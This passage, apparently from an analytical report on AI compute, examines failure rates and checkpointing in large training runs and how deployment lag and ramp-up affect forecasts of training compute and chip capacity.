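The GPUs can also copy their data to the CPUs' memory and resume training while the CPUs write it to storage. Foreman found that this cut the pause to 5.4 seconds. With that pause, the best interval between saves falls to just under six minutes and the total time lost to 3.2%. An early version of this method crashed large jobs because the background writes competed with training for the network. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance can save after every step with pauses of at most 0.04 seconds, slowing training by less than 1%.

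The formula leaves out the time to detect a failure and restart, because that time is the same however often the run saves. Once saves take little time, restarts cause most of the loss. A ten-minute restart every three hours wastes 5.6% of the run's time.

### What interruptions cost

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs is the usual reference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, one every 3.1 hours on average. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 58.7% to GPU problems. Effective training time still exceeded 90%, so the run lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

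Later papers, including *TrainMover* (2024) and one by Wan and colleagues, cite a failure every 2.7 or 2.8 hours for this run. That matches 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Hardware failures alone occurred about every four hours.

The next table compares Llama 3 with more recent runs. The rates assume eight GPUs per server and, for ByteDance, a 30-day month.

| Run | GPUs | Unplanned interruptions | Per 1,000 servers per day | Effective training time |
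|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 | Over 90% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 678 | 2.3 | 95–97% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 155 in three months | 1.4 | Up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 94 in one month | 2.6 | Lower than for the dense model |
| Beam | 6,144 | 103 in 20.2 days | 6.6 | 77% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, while a dense model uses all of them.)

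These counts aren't strictly comparable, because ByteDance's include incidents that engineers fixed by going back to older code, and Beam's include every recovery. Still, a high failure rate doesn't have to waste much time. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had an interruption about every 2.6 hours but lost only 3% to 5% of its time, an average of five to eight minutes per interruption.

Beam did much worse, losing at least 3.3 days, not counting 1.7 days when the cluster was busy with other work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 9.7 minutes from failure to the first resumed step, so 103 recoveries at that speed would take about 17 hours. Most of the loss therefore came from something else, probably a few very slow recoveries and a lot of repeated work.

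### Whether clusters become more reliable with age

OpenAI has made the clearest statement that failures are more common early in training runs on a new generation of hardware. In a 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5, excerpted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the team said that "the failure rates are quite significant earlier in the run", but that they later "drop significantly" and uptime improves. The team gave no figures.

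Part of that improvement probably came from software. OpenAI started the run with many known problems unsolved. One bug caused a crash every hundred to thousand steps. *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood's notes on the discussion, quotes an engineer calling it "very easy to dismiss". The team eventually traced it to a summation function in PyTorch, the standard software library for training. Correcting the function also fixed several faults that had looked unrelated.

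Meta's Llama 3 account gives only totals for the 54 days, so it doesn't show whether failures became rarer over that time. A later Meta job on 32,000 GPUs had 39% fewer unplanned interruptions per server than the Llama 3 run. The comparison is rough, because better software and faster removal of bad servers could explain the difference as well as hardware aging could.

The causes changed too. Salpekar and colleagues report that faults in the GPUs' computing circuits, once the top cause of interruptions, had fallen to 7.4% of them. GPU memory was now the top cause at 22.9%, up from 17.2% in the Llama 3 run. Memory faults per server fell by about a fifth, but their share rose because other faults fell faster. Faults in drives and other devices on the servers' internal connections rose from a negligible share to 18%, partly because of a bug in the drives' built-in software. Frontier's engineers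 saw similar "seasons", in which one kind of fault gave way to another.

ByteDance's experience was the reverse of OpenAI's. Wan and colleagues report that failures became more frequent toward the end of both long runs. They blame new code for training on long texts, which failed several times, and wear from months of continuous use. They don't give failure rates for the early and late parts of the runs either.

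The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models whose training began on a new cluster before it entered production. Hardware caused most of the interruptions, but the report gives no failure rate. Early access still helped, because after the cluster opened to other users, every restarted job had to wait in a queue for enough free nodes.

Differences between clusters may be larger than any effect of age. *TrainMover* cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta. Llama 3 trained on 16 times as many GPUs and ran for about three hours between unexpected interruptions. At the smaller job's failure rate per server, it would have been interrupted about every half hour, so its rate was about six times lower.

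New chips can also undo earlier gains. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s. Those H100s had 2.4 times as much memory, so the rate per gigabyte was about a third higher.

None of these developers has published weekly or monthly failure rates for a single cluster. The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that early failures are worse, at least for new hardware, but it doesn't show by how much. ASCI White, whose MTBF rose from 5 to 40 hours in two years, is a better-documented example than any AI cluster.

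### Tuning during the run

Speed improvements within a run are easier to measure. ByteDance began both of its runs with a basic version of the training code and replaced it several times as engineers found faster methods. Wan and colleagues report that MFU rose 1.25-fold for the dense model and 1.58-fold for the mixture-of-experts model. Engineers often waited until the next failure to deploy their changes, since the job had to restart then anyway.

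Those gains are much larger than better reliability could have added. Raising effective training time from 90% to 97% yields only 8% more training. The dense model's gain is close to Frontier's 23% rise on HPL, and the mixture-of-experts model probably gained more because its software was less mature. Both gains also depend on how slow the first version was, so a developer who started with well-tuned code would gain less.

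According to *GPT 4.5*, the projected time to finish OpenAI's training run was about two years at one point and shrank as the team fixed problems. OpenAI hasn't published the training speeds before and after the fixes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from faster steps and how much from fewer crashes.

### When a job reaches 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting also takes longer on larger clusters. Reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds for 98,000, and the first step after a restart can take several minutes. A full recovery took up to ten minutes even after a lot of work to shorten it, which leaves as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. Repeating the work done since the last checkpoint would lower that figure further.

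The 18-minute figure calls for some caution because it implies 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, 2.8 times the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. At the smaller job's rate, a 100,000-GPU job would fail every 50 minutes, and effective training time would be about 80% without any software changes. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger cluster may have been newer, or the network between its buildings may have added failures.

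Their solution is to stop treating the job as a single unit. They divide the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the other 11 keep training. The repaired group copies the current model from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to its first shared step, which brings it back in line with the others. Assuming that everything stops for 3 minutes and 11 groups then run for the remaining 7 minutes of the repair, effective training time is

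(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

(The paper misprints the last fraction as 11/18, which would give 68%.)

Meta tested this once on 98,000 GPUs by killing one group. The others stalled for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined, or 4.7 minutes in all. The formula's three-minute total apparently assumes that two later fixes work at full scale, which the team hadn't yet been able to test. With the measured stalls, the formula gives about 72%. In experiments on 256 GPUs, the team found that dropping groups had no lasting effect on the model.

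### Training runs and record HPL runs

Allen and colleagues write that Aurora's failure rates match those of recent large AI clusters, citing Llama 3 as one example. They give no number for Aurora, but its record HPL run, which took 4.4 hours on 55,404 GPUs, can be used for a rough check. At Llama 3's interruption rate per GPU, that run would have been interrupted every 55 minutes on average and would have finished about once in 120 tries. At the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, it would have finished about once in 19 tries. Aurora's HPL runs were therefore probably more reliable than Meta's training jobs, unless the team was very lucky. Meta's counts include software faults and maintenance, which a team preparing a record attempt can partly avoid.

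Frontier's measured failure rate depends heavily on which failures are counted. Its node failure logs for 2024 imply 0.12 failures per 1,000 GPUs per day, a quarter of Llama 3's 0.47. But the HACC test jobs, in which engineers counted every kind of failure, failed at about four times the logged rate, nearly the same as Llama 3. Allen and colleagues' comparison is therefore plausible for scientific machines in general if it covers every kind of interruption.

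The same failure rate does far more damage to an HPL run than to a training run. An HPL node holds pieces of the matrix that exist nowhere else, so that data is lost if the node fails. HPL is also timed from start to finish, so even a run that could recover would score lower. A training run can reload a checkpoint after a crash and lose only minutes of a job that lasts months. If it keeps several copies of the model, it may not have to stop.

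Training jobs also don't need the whole machine. Foreman's team reserves 522 Aurora nodes for a job that uses 512, and the launch software swaps in one of the ten spares when a node fails. A developer that trains on 90% of its cluster takes about 11% longer, and can repair the remaining nodes or use them for other jobs. By contrast, an HPL run that leaves out 10% of the nodes scores about 10% lower, and the score is its only result. AI companies can also combine clusters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster was big enough.

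A cluster can therefore be useful for training long before it could complete a record HPL run. An HPL run on 100,000 H100s would take a little over an hour if each chip ran as fast as those in Microsoft's Eagle and the matrix filled 80% of memory. With a failure every 18 minutes, about one in 36 attempts would finish, and with a failure every 50 minutes, about one in four would. A training job that restarts completely after each failure would make progress about 44% of the time at the higher failure rate and 80% at the lower one.

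## What ramp-up changes in forecasts of AI training compute

Ramp-up affects AI training less than it affects benchmark scores, because a training run can start on part of a cluster and recover from crashes. Forecasters still have to allow for it. A run uses less compute in total if some of its chips arrive after it starts, and the industry has less computing power in use than it has bought, because some chips are not yet installed.

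### One training run

Outsiders usually estimate the compute of a training run, meaning its total number of operations, from the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the standard formula:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves over its whole length, which equals its MFU multiplied by its effective training time. For a finished model, outsiders can sometimes count the operations directly. *DES-LOC* (2025) uses a common approximation for language models, six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Ramp-up doesn't affect that count, but forecasters rarely know the size of a future model, so they have to start from the hardware.

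Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40% utilization. Each chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 7.78 × 10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

Using the 8-bit peak, on which H100-equivalents (H100e) are based, would double the answer. The doubled figure would be right only for a run that does its arithmetic in 8 bits.

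Now suppose that half of the chips are there on the first day and the rest arrive at a steady rate over the first 30 days. On average a quarter of the cluster is missing during that month, which costs as much as 7.5 days of the whole cluster. The total falls by 8.3%, to 2.85 × 10^26. If a share *f* of the chips arrives steadily over the first *r* days of a run of *T* days, the loss is

*f* × *r* / (2*T*).

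| Half the chips arrive over | 90-day run | 180-day run | 270-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8.3% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| 90 days | 25% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

The uncertainty in utilization is larger than the 8.3% loss from ramp-up. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30% to 50%, which gives 2.3 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26 operations in the example. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) calls 30% a reasonable baseline, while *DES-LOC* cites research that reached 50% even for models with a trillion parameters. Utilization can vary by more than the ramp-up loss even within a single model family. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, and the upper figure is 13% higher than the lower.

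A new cluster may also fail more often at first. If effective training time were 70% (an illustrative figure) for the first 30 days and 90% after that, the run would deliver 7% less compute than at 90% throughout, or 14% less counting the late chips as well.

Errors in utilization can go either way, but ramp-up always lowers the total. Forecasts that ignore it are therefore slightly too high on average, and averaging many of them doesn't remove the error. The error is still small compared with the trend. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2018, so an 8% loss equals about three weeks of growth. The developer can also make up the loss by training for another 7.5 days.

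### The whole stock of chips

Estimates of the world's AI computing power often start from chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, which means that it doubles every seven months. If every chip starts work *L* months after its sale, the capacity in use is

capacity in use = capacity sold × 2^(−*L*/7).

With a deployment lag of three months, capacity in use is 0.74 times capacity sold, or 26% below it. This ratio stays constant, so both grow 3.3-fold a year, with capacity in use three months behind.

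Chips can also come into use gradually. If each month's purchases start work evenly over the following six months, averaging the factor over all delays from zero to six months gives

(1 − 2^(−6/7)) / (6 × ln 2 / 7) = 0.75,

a reduction of 25%. The average delay is again three months, but the loss is slightly smaller because the chips that start soonest come partly from the most recent purchases, which are also the largest.

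A wider spread of delays makes a much bigger difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start almost immediately. With 3.3-fold annual growth, 54% of the capacity sold would be in use. A forecaster who applied the typical one-year delay to every chip would get 30%, and one who applied the average delay of eight months would get 45%.

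A fixed pattern of delays never changes the growth rate, but a changing one does. If the lag lengthens by one month a year, the capacity in use moves only 11 months along the sales curve in each calendar year. Growth drops to

3.3^(11/12) = 3.0 times a year.

After five years the capacity in use would be 39% lower than with a constant lag. Shortening the lag has the opposite effect. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If an operator whose purchases grow 3.3-fold a year cut its lag by two months within one year, its working capacity would grow 4.0-fold that year. The extra growth is a one-time gain, so a forecast that extended the 4.0-fold rate into the next year would be too high.

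The industry's lag varies. Epoch AI cites reports that overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early 2025, even after cloud companies had received the servers. Epoch argues that such a problem can't last long without reducing sales, because customers will eventually stop buying chips they can't install. Strong sales figures are therefore some evidence that installation went reasonably well in the months before.

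### Whether past trends already include the lag

Many forecasts extend a past trend, and the argument for leaving out a ramp-up correction is that past machines also took time to reach full performance. This works if the trend counts machines from the day they started running. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers and dates each one by when it first became operational. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with a 90% range of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Performance grew 2.7-fold a year for company machines and 1.9-fold for public ones.

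Extending that trend gives a leading machine in June 2030 with two million chips and a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10^22 operations a second. Adding a separate deployment lag would count the delay twice, but the forecaster still has to multiply by utilization, because Pilz and colleagues add up advertised peak speeds.

Sales trends don't include the lag, and a forecaster who turns them into capacity in use has to subtract it. The growth rates should still match if the lag is steady, and the 2026 figures are roughly consistent with that:

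| Measure | Growth per year | Dated by |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | First operation |
| Largest single AI data center, since August 2024 | 3.3 | Estimated operation |
| Chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | Sale |
| Total capacity, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 | Sale |

The single-site figure is the least certain of the four. It comes from ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied the data at random to simulate measurement errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. Epoch has since lowered its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site, which supplied two of the observations. This probably changes the trend little, because New Carlisle had already come close to the original Prometheus estimate in March.

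Despite this agreement, the lag could still be slowly getting longer. With total capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, a lag that lengthens by one month a year would reduce growth to 2.4-fold, and none of the four measures is precise enough to show the difference.

Sales growth has slowed, independently of installation. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Slower growth also reduces the effect of a constant lag. With a three-month lag, capacity in use is 21% below capacity sold at 2.6-fold annual growth and 26% below at 3.3-fold.

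Quarterly sales are also uneven, so the gap can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100e. That is almost twice the capacity of Colossus 2. With a one-quarter lag, none of it would have been running at the end of the third quarter.

### Lead times that grow with scale

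Epoch AI has argued that past trends will overstate future growth because each larger step takes longer to build. Its term "lead time" covers the whole period from planning a project to deploying the model, which includes far more than the deployment lag. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, and it would cost too much to gamble on. They are therefore likely to scale up about tenfold at a time and wait for the returns from each step before paying for the next. The waits get longer as spending moves from renting chips to building power plants and chip factories.

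| Investment in computing | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

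Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in the cost of a cluster adds about a year to its lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch's adjustment for longer lead times moves the date to about 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would move it only to about 2032. The rest of the delay apparently comes from how Epoch accumulates the lead times.

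A tenfold increase takes 2.9 years at 2.2-fold annual growth. Adding a year extends that to 3.9 years and lowers growth to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch accepts that the added delay could be as short as four months for each tenfold increase, which would leave growth at 2.0-fold a year. It also names several ways to shorten lead times, such as applying for permits before funding is in place, and cites xAI's quick construction of Colossus.

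The 2026 spending figures don't show this slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above 2.2-fold. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion site, one of Epoch's examples of a long lead time, in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch's later list of the largest sites has it reaching 3.7 million H100e in January 2028.

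The spending figures may only mean that the limit hasn't been reached yet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry by renting a larger share of existing chips, which requires no new chip factories. If they started at 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold, they would reach 80% in a little over three years. After that, their growth would depend on how quickly the industry can add capacity.

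The record for the largest single site may show the effect sooner. Epoch expects no data center to be meaningfully bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects a return to trend, but Hyperion's projected 3.7 million H100e would be about 30% below the trend line for that date. A pause of more than a year followed by a catch-up could reflect longer lead times or just the usual unevenness of a record set by a few sites.

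Even if Epoch is right about lead times, its argument applies mainly to a developer's total computing power and only later to its largest training runs. Epoch thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, because developers could devote more of their chips to training.

### Clusters that open in stages

Developers lose much less computing while a site fills up if they use each building as it opens. Based on Epoch's dates for Abilene, the earlier buildings would have supplied about 145 million H100e-days between late September 2025 and November 1, 2026, when the last two buildings are planned to open. The finished campus would need 143 days to supply as much. A developer who waited for the whole site would have given up more computing than a 90-day run on the finished campus provides.

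Similarly, Colossus 1 had 100,000 GPUs running from early September 2024 and 200,000 by mid-February 2025. Over those five and a half months, the first 100,000 supplied up to 84 days' worth of the finished cluster's compute.

Using a site before it is finished doesn't remove the delay for the largest runs, because six smaller buildings that open one after another aren't the same as one big cluster. Some of the early computing also goes to experiments and to serving users. A site's size can therefore be a poor guide to the size of its training runs, even after all its chips are running. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s by late 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. A forecaster who had put the full cluster into the training-compute formula would have overestimated that run's compute by a factor of about three, which is far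 more than ramp-up could explain.

How long a run can usefully last also affects how much late chips matter. Suppose a developer has to finish in *T* months and can wait *S* months for a larger cluster before starting. If the available capacity grows at a continuous rate *g*, the run's total compute is proportional to (*T* − *S*) × e^(*gS*). Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives the best length:

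*T* − *S* = 1/*g*.

The longest training run worth doing is about 10 months if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and 12.6 months at 2.6-fold. A longer run would achieve more by starting later on more chips. A constant deployment lag doesn't change the growth rate, so it doesn't affect this limit. A lag that lengthens by a month a year cuts annual growth from 3.3-fold to 3.0-fold and raises the limit to 11 months, and the longer run makes up for some of the chips delayed by the lag.

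The model assumes, unrealistically, that capacity grows smoothly and that the chips are worth nothing once the run is over. In practice, developers weigh further training against the drawbacks of a later release. Still, the limit gives a rough idea of how far they can extend a run. Large runs have often lasted up to about 90 days, and run lengths have grown by about 30% a year over the past decade. A developer with a 90-day run can easily add a week to make up for late chips. If run lengths kept growing at that rate, they would reach about nine months by 2030, and a month-long ramp-up would reduce a run's total compute by less than 3%. But a developer whose run was already close to the limit would gain little by extending it, and a cluster that arrived months late would reduce the run's compute or delay the release.

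### What carries over from scientific machines

AI clusters, like exascale machines, have some faults that appear only at full scale, and their software keeps improving long after the hardware is ready. A forecast that uses a mature cluster's utilization for a new cluster's first run is therefore probably too high.

The delay before a scientific supercomputer opens to users doesn't apply to AI chips. AI operators skip the long acceptance tests and the early science period, and they lose rental income while chips sit idle. If all AI chips took 18 months to start work, as long as Frontier took to open to its users, and sales doubled every seven months, only 17% of the capacity sold would be in use.

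The five exascale machines reach between 51% and 82% of their peak performance on HPL, but AI training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of their cluster's peak. A forecaster who used the HPL figure for an AI cluster would therefore overestimate its training compute by roughly half or more.

One late site usually makes little difference to total AI compute because the industry has dozens of large sites, whereas one late machine can change a year's exascale total. The exception is an industry-wide problem such as the GB200 overheating. Forecasts of the largest single site or training run are more like exascale forecasts, because only a few sites could set the record.

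### How published estimates treat the lag

Published estimates of AI compute handle the deployment lag in different ways, even when they come from the same organization.

| Estimate | Data | Treatment of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, leading machines | Machines dated by first operation | Already in the trend |
| Epoch AI, total capacity since 2022 | Chip sales | No correction |
| Epoch AI, coverage of its list of sites | Working sites and chip sales | Three months |
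| Epoch AI, working chips at the end of 2025 | Chip sales | One quarter, with two as an alternative |
| Epoch AI, chips used by Google and Meta | Chips owned | 0.5 to 2 quarters, median about one |

Epoch notes that the capacity actually available may differ "on the margin" from its uncorrected sales estimate because of lags. The difference is marginal for the growth rate but not for the level. By Epoch's figures, companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million would have been working with a one-quarter lag, and 12 million with a two-quarter lag. The choice of lag also affects Epoch's estimate that its list of sites covered 26% of the world's capacity in March 2026. Epoch compared the list with total chip sales as of three months earlier, and with a six-month lag the coverage would be about 32%.

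Epoch's September 2026 estimates for Google and Meta use a range of lags, which is probably the best approach given how little direct evidence there is. The median estimates are that 69% of Google's chips and 75% of Meta's were working at the end of 2025. Applying a single three-month lag to the growth rate of each company's chip stock that year gives 72% and 77%, which is close enough for most purposes. The uncertainty is wide, though, with a 90% range for Google of 55% to 87%.

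OpenAI disclosed its data centers' power, so the lag affects the estimate of its computing power through the mix of chips. Nvidia's newer chips do more 8-bit operations per watt, and a longer lag means fewer of them were running by the end of 2025. This effect alone multiplies the estimated computing power per megawatt by between 0.83 and 1.16.

Ramp-up delays matter little in long-range forecasts because other uncertainties are much larger. Epoch AI estimated that a network of U.S. data centers could have enough power by 2030 for a training run of between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 operations. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, while a three-month lag changes the capacity in use by at most 25%. The time needed to build power stations matters more, and Epoch expects that developers who plan three to five years ahead could get significantly more power than the range is based on.
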